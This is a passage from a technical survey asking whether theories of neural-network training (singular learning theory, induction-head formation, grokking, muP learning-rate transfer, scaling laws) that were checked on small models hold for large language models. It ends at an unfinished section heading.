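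The agreement was weaker for the smallest model, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the largest. The correlation between the two stayed high on four of six tests but was lower on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. Predictions for individual SQuAD questions were also less consistent than the averages.

These comparisons involve large changes, such as replacing the whole source of the text. Predicting the effect of reweighting individual examples, as in the Gemma experiment, requires finer agreement between small and large models. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with image networks, using TRAK to estimate the influence of each training image. On ImageNet, estimates from the largest network, with about 100 million parameters, predicted the results of retraining that network with a score of 0.21. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller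 scored at least 0.19. Size made little difference, but even the largest network's score was low, so a better method might reveal larger differences between sizes.

They also used small language models to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. All the selected sets were much better than random ones, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Selecting the best examples seems to require a closer match in size than comparing whole datasets. The results are encouraging for moderate increases in size, but a trillion-parameter model is about 1,300 times larger than the largest language model in this study, so most of the gap to frontier models remains untested.

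### Whether successful steering supports the theory

The Gemma experiment supports using a covariance to choose training data. It is weaker evidence for singular learning theory, because the covariance formula would be the same even if the theory's claims about flat directions and the LLC were false. According to Wang and colleagues, the theory's contribution is a proof by Elliott and Murfet that the estimates converge to the right values in singular models. The proof assumes that t grows without limit, but the experiment used t = 300. It also assumes that the sampler is accurate, which nobody can guarantee.

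The settings also suggest that the shape of the loss may have mattered little. With a localization strength of 50,000, the damping g/t is about 167. In the quadratic approximation, a direction of curvature 10 then contributes only 6% less than a flat one with the same gradients. The prediction is therefore nearly proportional to the product of the two gradients in all but the steepest directions, and GradSim calculates that product. The approximation may be poor across 9 billion parameters, because many small movements add up and the losses may not stay linear. A useful test would be to calculate the weights from gradient products or EK-FAC, tune them with equal care and retrain. If they worked as well, the result would give no particular support to singular learning theory.

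An earlier experiment by Wang and Murfet tests the theory more directly, because it uses the LLC to make a prediction. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. One possible algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested, and another checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two algorithms classify a string such as ")(" differently, but both fit the training data perfectly. The free-energy formula implies that the posterior should give more weight to the one with the lower LLC.

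Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affected the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise the LLC of the solution they didn't want. After retraining, the proportion of models that learned each algorithm shifted as they intended. The strings that mattered most had brackets that were almost correctly nested, or almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The shift may therefore have happened simply because extra examples of these kinds make one algorithm easier for gradient descent to find.

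The prediction also depends on a link between the posterior and gradient descent that is unproven, though Wang and Murfet consider their results further evidence for it. To repeat the bracket experiment in a large language model, researchers would first have to identify two competing solutions and then estimate how the data affect the LLC of each.

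## Sudden changes in learning in small and large models

Singular learning theory describes learning as a series of switches between competing solutions, and some theories from physics also predict sudden changes. Researchers have seen sudden changes in many small models. To tell whether large models also change suddenly, they first need a definition of "sudden" based on more than the shape of a curve.

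### Phase transitions and S-shaped curves

In physics, a phase transition in the strict sense gets sharper as the system grows. The switch in the earlier free-energy example behaves this way. The local learning coefficients (LLCs) of the two solutions differed by 20, and the switch came at about 1,457 examples. The range in which neither solution is favoured by more than 10 to 1 is about 53 examples wide, or 3.7% of 1,457. If the LLCs differed by 200, the switch would come at about 19,800 examples, and the range would be 0.3% of that.

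A curve can also look sudden without any competition between solutions. One example is the two-parameter network with output a·b·x, started at a = b = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.05. Each parameter's slope is proportional to the other parameter, so progress is slow while both are small. The output passes 10% of the right answer at step 13 and 90% at step 34. From a = b = 0.001, it takes about 61 steps to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 21. The longer wait makes the rise look more abrupt on a plot.

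Studies also differ in the quantity against which they measure sudden changes. Watanabe's formula concerns the number of examples, while most experiments follow one network through training. Cullen and colleagues therefore ask separately which solution the posterior concentrates on and when gradient descent reaches it. The debate about "emergent abilities" mostly concerns a third quantity, the size of the finished model.

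### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide training into stages. They trained a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward blocks and about 3 million parameters. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat when plotted against the logarithm of training time. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage.

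| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer attention heads began to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer heads began to continue repeated patterns |
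| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |

Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. But the stages are less sharply separated inside the network. The heads that later formed the pattern-copying circuit began to work together during LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably.

The estimated LLC fell during LM3 and late in the training of a second model, a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned linear regression. In the second model, many of the final normalization weights went to zero as the LLC fell. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, so it is consistent with the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues say no theory fully accounts for these stages. They present the two models as case studies and expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

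The Pythia measurements seem to fit that expectation, since the estimated LLC rose smoothly in models above 70 million parameters. But the checkpoints in the compression study start at step 2,000, after the models had processed 4.2 billion tokens, so they don't cover the start of the best-documented sudden change in language models.

A single LLC for the whole model can also hide changes in its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied the same 3-million-parameter language model with two variants of the LLC. In the weight-refined LLC, the sampler changes only one component's weights. In the data-refined LLC, the loss comes from a chosen kind of text, such as code.

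Groups of heads with similarly shaped weight-refined curves over training matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many token sequences had higher values than heads that followed a simple rule. Two pattern-copying heads ended with nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Removing that head mostly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the measurement.

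Wang and colleagues trust the order of the values but not their size. Even the order may be less reliable in larger models, because the estimates for Pythia-1B tracked changes between neighbouring checkpoints poorly.

### Induction heads

The pattern-copying heads are called induction heads. If "Marta Kowalski" appears early in a text and "Marta" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalski". This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds the token whose record is "Marta", here "Kowalski", and copies it.

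*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training, including a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every standard model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, with about the same final size in all the models. The training loss also showed a small bump.

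The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. Removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of earlier text. The researchers also modified the architecture so that a single head could access the previous token's information. One-layer models then went through the sudden change, which they normally never do, and deeper models went through it earlier. The researchers did no removal experiments on the large models and had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run.

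Each of those snapshots came at double the training step of the one before, and the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is only one doubling wide. The snapshots are therefore too far apart to show whether the change gets sharper in larger models, as a strict phase transition would. But the change happens at about the same point in training in models that differ a thousandfold in size.

Later studies confirm the timing. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Heads that pick out the right name in sentences about two people appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles later, but others took over and the overall algorithm stayed the same.

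Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for when the heads start to form, using models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch means that the heads appear after 55% more tokens but 23% fewer steps. This helps explain why the timing is so consistent within a model family, since all the Pythia models used the same batch size and sequence length.

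The formula works less well across model families. For Pythia it gives 0.8 billion tokens, which is plausible for the start of the change. For Anthropic's models it gives about 0.4 billion, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion even in the small ones. Part of the delay may come from the learning rate, which rose until 1.5 billion tokens in those small models. Predicting the timing in a new frontier model would therefore require more information than its batch size and sequence length.

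Two studies of small models explain why the change looks sudden. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network's activity fixed during training and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 effective parameters and found that three of them were enough to reproduce the induction head's formation and the drop in loss. A circuit that needs several parts to work together should develop like the product a·b, slowly at first and then quickly. On this account, the change follows an S-shaped curve and doesn't require a switch between competing solutions.

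In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Induction heads formed early in all three, but the heads that first did the job and those that did it at the end overlapped by only about a third. Xu also measured the share of heads that were attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token. This share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo 1B, but rose gradually in Pythia 1B and in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same kind of data as OLMo.

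Induction heads may also matter less for the abilities people care about. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, who found that a different set of heads is responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. The original result is still the standard account in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026. Repeating that result on newer open models is difficult because the first published checkpoints often come too late. OLMoE's first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads.

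### Grokking in toy tasks and in pretraining

Grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing, first appeared in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Physicists have mapped it to a strict phase transition in some two-layer networks. Inside a network, however, the change can be gradual. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition and found that some measures of the underlying circuit improve before test accuracy jumps. Grokking is also unreliable, and most of the networks Lakkapragada trained never showed it.

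Language-model pretraining differs greatly from these experiments because the model sees most of its text only once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion total parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

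They report "local" grokking, in which accuracy on a group of test questions jumps some time after the loss on similar training texts has levelled off, but they found no moment when the whole model grokked. The delay was longer for groups of texts that the model memorized later.

The jump is partly a result of grouping test questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. For example, the model answers every question in the checkpoint 6 group incorrectly at checkpoint 5 and correctly from checkpoint 6 on, so accuracy in that group must jump from 0 to 100%, even if the model improved gradually overall. The grouping does less to produce the delay, but ten checkpoints measure it only roughly.

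Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize that study for its fine-tuning step and its lack of held-out examples. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They split the test by whether a sentence's critical phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five types of grammar rule, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on sentences whose critical phrase had appeared in training than on the others.

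Random splits of the same sizes rarely gave such a large lag, so it is probably not due to chance. But phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, and a model may learn those sooner without memorizing anything. The largest of these models is also far smaller than OLMoE, so the better-controlled study provides little evidence about large models. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), prolonged training produced no grokking. Accuracy reached about 98% on familiar kinds of arithmetic problems but stayed at zero on the held-out kind.

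### A smooth loss as the sum of many jumps

Even if large models learn every skill suddenly, their loss curves could be smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it has either learned or not. They number the skills from most to least used and assume that the model learns them in that order. The share of predictions that need skill k is

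p_k = c · k^(−(α+1)),

where c and α are constants. Suppose every prediction needs one skill and has a loss of b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. After n skills, the loss above its minimum is

(b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (b − a) · (c/α) · n^(−α).

This is a power law in n. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). The table shows the case α = 1.

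| Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | Part of the excess loss that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Each new skill lowers the loss by less than the last, so the loss curve gets smoother as the model learns more. A smooth loss curve in a frontier model is therefore not evidence against sudden learning. The same argument would explain a smooth curve for the local learning coefficient (LLC), if each skill adds a little to it.

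Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. This confirms that many abrupt improvements can add up to a power law when the data have the structure the theory assumes.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Across the six smallest of seven Pythia models, the loss fell as a power law of size with exponent 0.083, but the largest model didn't fit this trend. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues explain as several skills contributing to the prediction. That may be true, but almost any falling curve can be written as a sum of small steps, so the explanation needs a separate test.

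One test of the model compares its predicted exponents with measured ones. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is used, a network has learned a number of skills proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) after S training steps. Its loss should then fall with training steps with exponent α/(α + 1), which is 0.077 for α = 0.083. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for size well but usually gives too low a value for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the two exponents are equal.

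A more direct test would change how often one skill is useful and measure when the model learns it. Under the simple rule, halving the frequency should double the time. Aoyama and colleagues ran a similar test, varying how many training passages contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made induction heads form faster once they had started forming, but had no statistically significant effect on when they started. The experiment covered only a few settings, so a moderate effect on timing remains possible, but the result does not support the simple rule.

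### Jumps that come from the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued the opposite, that models improve smoothly and the jumps come from how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. The probability that the whole answer is right is then *p*¹⁰.

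| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When only fully correct answers count, a model whose accuracy per token improves steadily from 50% to 99% seems to make no progress for a while and then acquire the ability quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on whole answers rose sharply with model size, but a measure that gave partial credit rose smoothly.

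This explains many reported jumps, but not the induction-head result, because that change is visible in the training loss, which has no threshold. Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures in one model, including a head's attention to the right token and the average rank of the right answer among all possible tokens. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly later than the rest. Schaeffer's argument also mostly concerns differences between finished models, whereas induction heads form during a single training run.

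A second reply draws on both finished models and checkpoints. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) reported that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This happened with continuous measures as well as with accuracy. For some purposes, the all-or-nothing score is also the relevant one. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a developer who wants to know when a model becomes able to write working attack code needs to predict the sharp rise in that score, even if a continuous measure improves smoothly.

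A smooth partial-credit score doesn't rule out sudden learning, because it is usually an average over many questions. If models suddenly learn to carry digits in one kind of sum at one size and in another kind at a larger size, their average score over all sums can still rise steadily. To tell sudden from gradual learning, researchers would have to measure one narrow skill on a continuous scale, at closely spaced checkpoints and over several training runs. This is easy to do for a model with 3 million parameters, but hardly anyone could do it for a frontier model.

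## Wide-network and scaling-law predictions compared across sizes

Wide-network theory predicts that under the maximal update parametrization, the best learning rate stays about the same as a network gets wider. Testing this doesn't require closely spaced checkpoints. Researchers have tested it on models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, and the results are the strongest evidence that a theory checked on small networks can hold for larger ones.

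### Settings tuned on a small model

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. Finding good ones takes many training runs, which are too expensive for most developers to do on a large model. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed tuning a much narrower copy of the model instead. If both models follow the maximal update rule, the small model's settings should work unchanged on the large one.

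Their largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small copy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the full model. They tried random combinations of settings on the copy, then trained the full model once with the best combination. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The full model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model.

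The comparison was not entirely fair. The rerun mistakenly encoded word positions differently. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, while the researchers had to train their own model in 32-bit because of numerical problems. They tried only one combination of settings on the large model, so they could not tell whether another would have been better.

A smaller experiment on translation was better controlled. For the same compute, the researchers could test 5 combinations of settings on a 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a 4-million-parameter version of it. They repeated the search 25 times, and the median translation score was 35.33 when they tuned on the smaller version and 35.00 when they tuned on the larger model directly. When they transferred settings between models that followed the standard rules, training diverged.

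Some settings do not transfer across model sizes. *Tensor Programs V* excludes weight decay and other settings that prevent overfitting, because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

### Learning-rate sweeps up to 10 billion parameters

Checking whether the best learning rate stays the same across model sizes requires trying several rates on the large model too. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) did this for four 12-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 8,192, training each run on about 190 billion tokens. The last column of the table gives the best rate as a multiple of 1/64, estimated by fitting a parabola to the three losses in the row.

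| Parameters | Loss at rate 1/256 | Loss at 1/64 | Loss at 1/16 | Estimated best rate, relative to 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 | 0.8 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 | 1.2 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 | 1.7 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 | 1.9 |

Of the three rates, 1/64 was best at every size, so tuning on the smallest model would have identified the best of the three for a model more than 4,000 times larger. The parabolas suggest that the true optimum rose by a factor of about 2.4, and Lingle also saw a slight drift in a finer sweep. The drift matters little here because, on the same parabola, the smallest model's best rate would raise the largest model's loss by only about 0.015.

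In a standard setup with one learning rate for all layers, the best rate fell from 1/64 at width 128 to 1/256 at width 512 and 1/1,024, the lowest rate tried, at width 2,048. This matches the 1/N scaling the theory predicts for hidden layers under Adam, where N is the width. At width 2,048, the narrowest model's best rate gave a loss of 7.2 instead of 2.7.

Lingle also varied the architecture and training method in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The learning rate transferred in most cases, but not from the smallest model when the normalization layers had trainable scale factors, attention used its usual scaling, or training used the common form of weight decay. The attention result is odd because changing that scaling only multiplied the attention scores by the same constant at every width. Transfer returned when Lingle used 32-bit arithmetic and averaged over three random seeds,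 so low precision and noise in a very narrow model likely caused the failure.

### Does successful transfer confirm the theory?

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of transformers at 14 widths, with 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared the maximal update rule with three alternatives, including standard initialization. Under all four, the best base learning rate stayed about the same across widths, as long as each type of layer had its own formula for scaling the rate. At 26.8 billion parameters with Adam, standard initialization reached a loss of 2.572, compared with 2.590 for the maximal update rule.

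This contradicts the argument in *Tensor Programs V* that only the maximal update rule should allow transfer. The disagreement is about alignment, meaning how far the small contributions to a neuron's input point the same way. If N contributions all do, their total grows like N, but if their signs are random, it grows only like √N. The maximal update rule guards against full alignment, including alignment between the output layer's initial weights and the changes in earlier layers. If those weights and changes don't align, a network with standard initialization can also learn features at infinite width.

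Everett and colleagues measured the alignment exponent during training, where 0.5 means random signs and 1 means full alignment. It never exceeded 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. In the output layer under the maximal update rule, it rose above 0.9 early on and then fell. They conclude that the original assumptions may be too cautious, in which case larger learning rates would be safe in wide models.

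Every model in these runs trained for only 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens, so the largest saw one token for every four parameters, far below the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. In other experiments where larger models trained for longer, the best learning rates seemed to fall faster with width. A formula that works for a fixed number of steps may therefore need changing for a real training run.

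Large models may also be less sensitive to their settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They suggest this is why many different methods of scaling settings work reasonably well. If so, successful transfer is a weaker test of the theory than it appears, although the loss of 7.2 in Lingle's standard setup shows that a large model can still train poorly with the wrong settings.

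The theory also doesn't explain why transfer is useful. Transfer is useful because wide models predict text better than narrow ones, which they wouldn't if narrow models were close to the infinite-width limit in every respect. In Lingle's experiment, the loss fell from 3.77 to 2.17 while the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 2.4. *Tensor Programs V* calls it a theoretical puzzle that the best settings approach their limit quickly as width grows, while the function the network computes approaches its own limit much more slowly. A correct forecast of the learning rate is therefore little evidence that the infinite-width theory describes what a large model has learned.

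### Adding layers

The maximal update rule covers width but not depth. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of scaling each layer's contribution in transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed about the same across depths with a factor of 1/D, where D is the depth, but shifted with a factor of 1/√D or no factor. Greg Yang and colleagues had earlier argued that no factor in this range could make settings transfer across depth.

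Dey and colleagues call their full set of rules CompleteP and attribute its advantage to avoiding a subtler form of lazy training. With 1/√D scaling, the features still change overall, but in a very deep network each layer's effect becomes nearly linear in its own weights. Only 1/D scaling prevents this. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than the maximal update rule for models with the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4% less for models with 179 layers.

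This supports the 1/D limit, but which infinite-depth limit matters more for transformers is still unresolved. The experiments reach the 126-layer depth of the largest Llama 3 model, but not its 405 billion parameters. They also leave out mixture-of-experts models, the design used for the largest open-weight models.

### Where networks of different widths agree

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language models of several widths under the maximal update rule, with the same training time for each. They compared the models' losses, predictions and internal features. The table gives the width from which the loss curves nearly agreed.

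| Data | Width | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (small generated images) | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet (photographs) | about 512 | four passes |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | about 4,000 | one pass |

Developers already use networks this wide or wider. Wide networks also gave similar outputs on individual test examples, represented the same inputs as similar, and had similar attention patterns. Infinite-width theory describes these properties directly, so this is better evidence for the theory than a stable learning rate is.

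The agreement ended late in training on ImageNet and text. Narrow networks did as well as wide ones at first but later fell behind, and the narrowest fell behind soonest. Part of the gap came from the randomness of the initial weights, whose effect researchers can average out by combining the outputs of many networks. But a single wide network still did better than a combined group of narrow ones.

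Late in training, the gap between a network's loss and the infinite-width loss shrank as a power of the width, with a different exponent for each task. The usual finite-width corrections don't describe this stage, because they predict a gap inversely proportional to the width on every task. When networks trained on repeated data from a set of 200,000 images, the training losses of different widths did not converge, even for the widest networks.

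Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency under lazy scaling, and they cite several earlier studies in which the fixed kernel described realistic networks poorly. The standard setup, with one learning rate for all layers, also becomes lazy at large width, so a very wide language model hardly changes its word embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. According to *Tensor Programs V*, settings do not transfer in that limit.

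### Loss curves that collapse onto one curve

Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed, but developers train larger models for longer. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues increased model size and training time together. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the pixels of small images. For each run, they divided the compute used so far by the total, and the excess loss (the loss above its estimated minimum) by its final value. After this rescaling, the loss curves for all sizes were almost identical.

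The collapse follows from a common form of scaling law. Suppose that, in suitable units, a model with p parameters has an excess loss of

t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

after t tokens. For a given amount of compute, the lowest loss comes when the first term is r = ν/μ times the second. If every model trains until it reaches that point, its excess loss after a fraction x of training is

(r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

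times the final value. The model's size has dropped out. With r = 1 and μ = 0.5, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final excess loss after a quarter of its training.

When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the curves for different model sizes differed less than the curves from runs of one model with different random seeds. The curves no longer matched when the models were scaled poorly. In the chess models, training length should have grown as the 1.02 power of model size. Using the 1.2 power instead clearly separated the curves, although it made the final losses only slightly worse.

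Collapse gives researchers a sensitive check on whether they have scaled a training run properly. It is weaker evidence about why networks learn as they do, because the derivation assumes the power laws.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in larger models. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters at the chip company Cerebras. Their loss curves collapsed when all the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and an optimizer whose memory of past updates covered the same share of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models differ from one another in the last two respects, and their curves don't collapse. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, a deviation from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss visibly rose. *Abra* (2026) also reports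 collapse in six image-generating diffusion models. A trillion-parameter model would be about 250 times the size of the largest of these language models.

### Fitted scaling laws and theories that derive them

Most scaling laws are fitted formulas. The usual one is

loss = E + A / (parameters)^a + B / (tokens)^b,

where researchers choose the five constants to match their own training runs. The formula doesn't explain why the loss follows power laws or why the exponents have the values they do.

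Fits to small models have misled developers before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the conflict to choices that affect small models most, such as how to count parameters and how well to tune each model.

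Lourie and colleagues show that small models can give a usable scaling law if researchers tune them thoroughly. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only 4 random combinations of settings per size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. But they warn that small errors grow with extrapolation. If the exponent for parameters is off by 0.01, the predicted contribution of model size to the loss is off by about 2% for a model eight times larger and about 10% for one 10,000 times larger.

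A theory of scaling should predict the exponents. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues derives a power law, but it assumes how often a model needs each skill instead of measuring it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate an exponent from two measurable properties of text. It describes how the loss falls with more data when model size and compute are not the limit. The argument has four steps:

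1. Two tokens that are n tokens apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens roughly as n^(−β).
2. In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in measured correlations is about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. Seeing more context makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty is above its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
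4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

They tested the formula with GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on WikiText and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. The GPT-2-style models had about 98 to 600 million parameters. The measured intervals in the table are for the GPT-2-style models and the eight smallest dataset sizes in each fit.

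| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Predicted fall in excess loss with ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

The theory has no free parameters, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any number to match the exponents they were predicting. The match is impressive, but the test is not fully independent of the models. They estimated γ from the losses of trained language models because nobody can count every possible long context, though different architectures gave similar values. They also had to choose the range of distances for each fit. The measured exponent for TinyStories fell to between 0.149 and 0.175 when they included all twelve dataset sizes. They expect the formula to fail once the useful distance approaches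 the model's maximum context length.

The formula also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, so a lazy network would follow a different law.

In these experiments, the useful distance was only a few tens of tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations already follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies a different exponent for larger datasets. It does not predict the exponents for model size or compute.

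### Developers' forecasts of loss

The best-known forecast for a frontier model is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after training began. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction closely matched the final loss. OpenAI did not publish the smaller models' sizes or the fitted constants, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

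Meta disclosed more in its 2024 report on Llama 3. It first forecast how much probability its 405-billion-parameter model would assign to the correct answers on a science test, then converted that into a forecast of accuracy, which was only slightly too low. Cerebras disclosed even more, publishing whole loss curves and the recipe for reproducing them, though for much smaller models.

These forecasts show that some regularities hold over very large increases in compute. They don't support any particular theory of training, because a fitted curve can extrapolate well whatever the reason for its shape.

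### Why a loss forecast doesn't predict particular abilities

As in the quantization model, a single ability may hardly change the average loss. If a new skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 100,000, the average loss falls by only 0.00002. In Lingle's 10-billion-parameter model, a fourfold change in the learning rate moved the loss by 0.002, a hundred times as much. A loss forecast can therefore be accurate to three decimal places and still not show whether the model will have the skill.

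Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On others, performance jumped, got worse with size, or got worse before it improved. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. This helps developers compare designs, but not predict which abilities come with a loss that no model has yet reached. Developers also change their training data between generations, so equal losses no longer imply similar abilities.

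Researchers have tried more flexible formulas, direct forecasts from compute, and forecasts that first predict the probability of the correct answer, as Meta's did. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), reliable prediction remains difficult.

Training after pretraining also complicates prediction, since it can greatly improve a skill that the pretraining loss hardly reflects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the accuracy that the best models reach after all their training, given the compute used for pretraining. The paper fits this upper limit to earlier generations of models and checks it on later ones, where it stayed fairly stable for four of six tasks. A developer can use such a limit to estimate what accuracy is attainable on an existing benchmark, but not to predict an ability that no benchmark measures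 yet.

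## Curvature and training stability compared across sizes

Wide networks trained under the maximal update parametrization keep about the same best learning rate as their width increases. The highest usable learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves, so this suggests that some measure of curvature also stays about the same.

### The edge of stability

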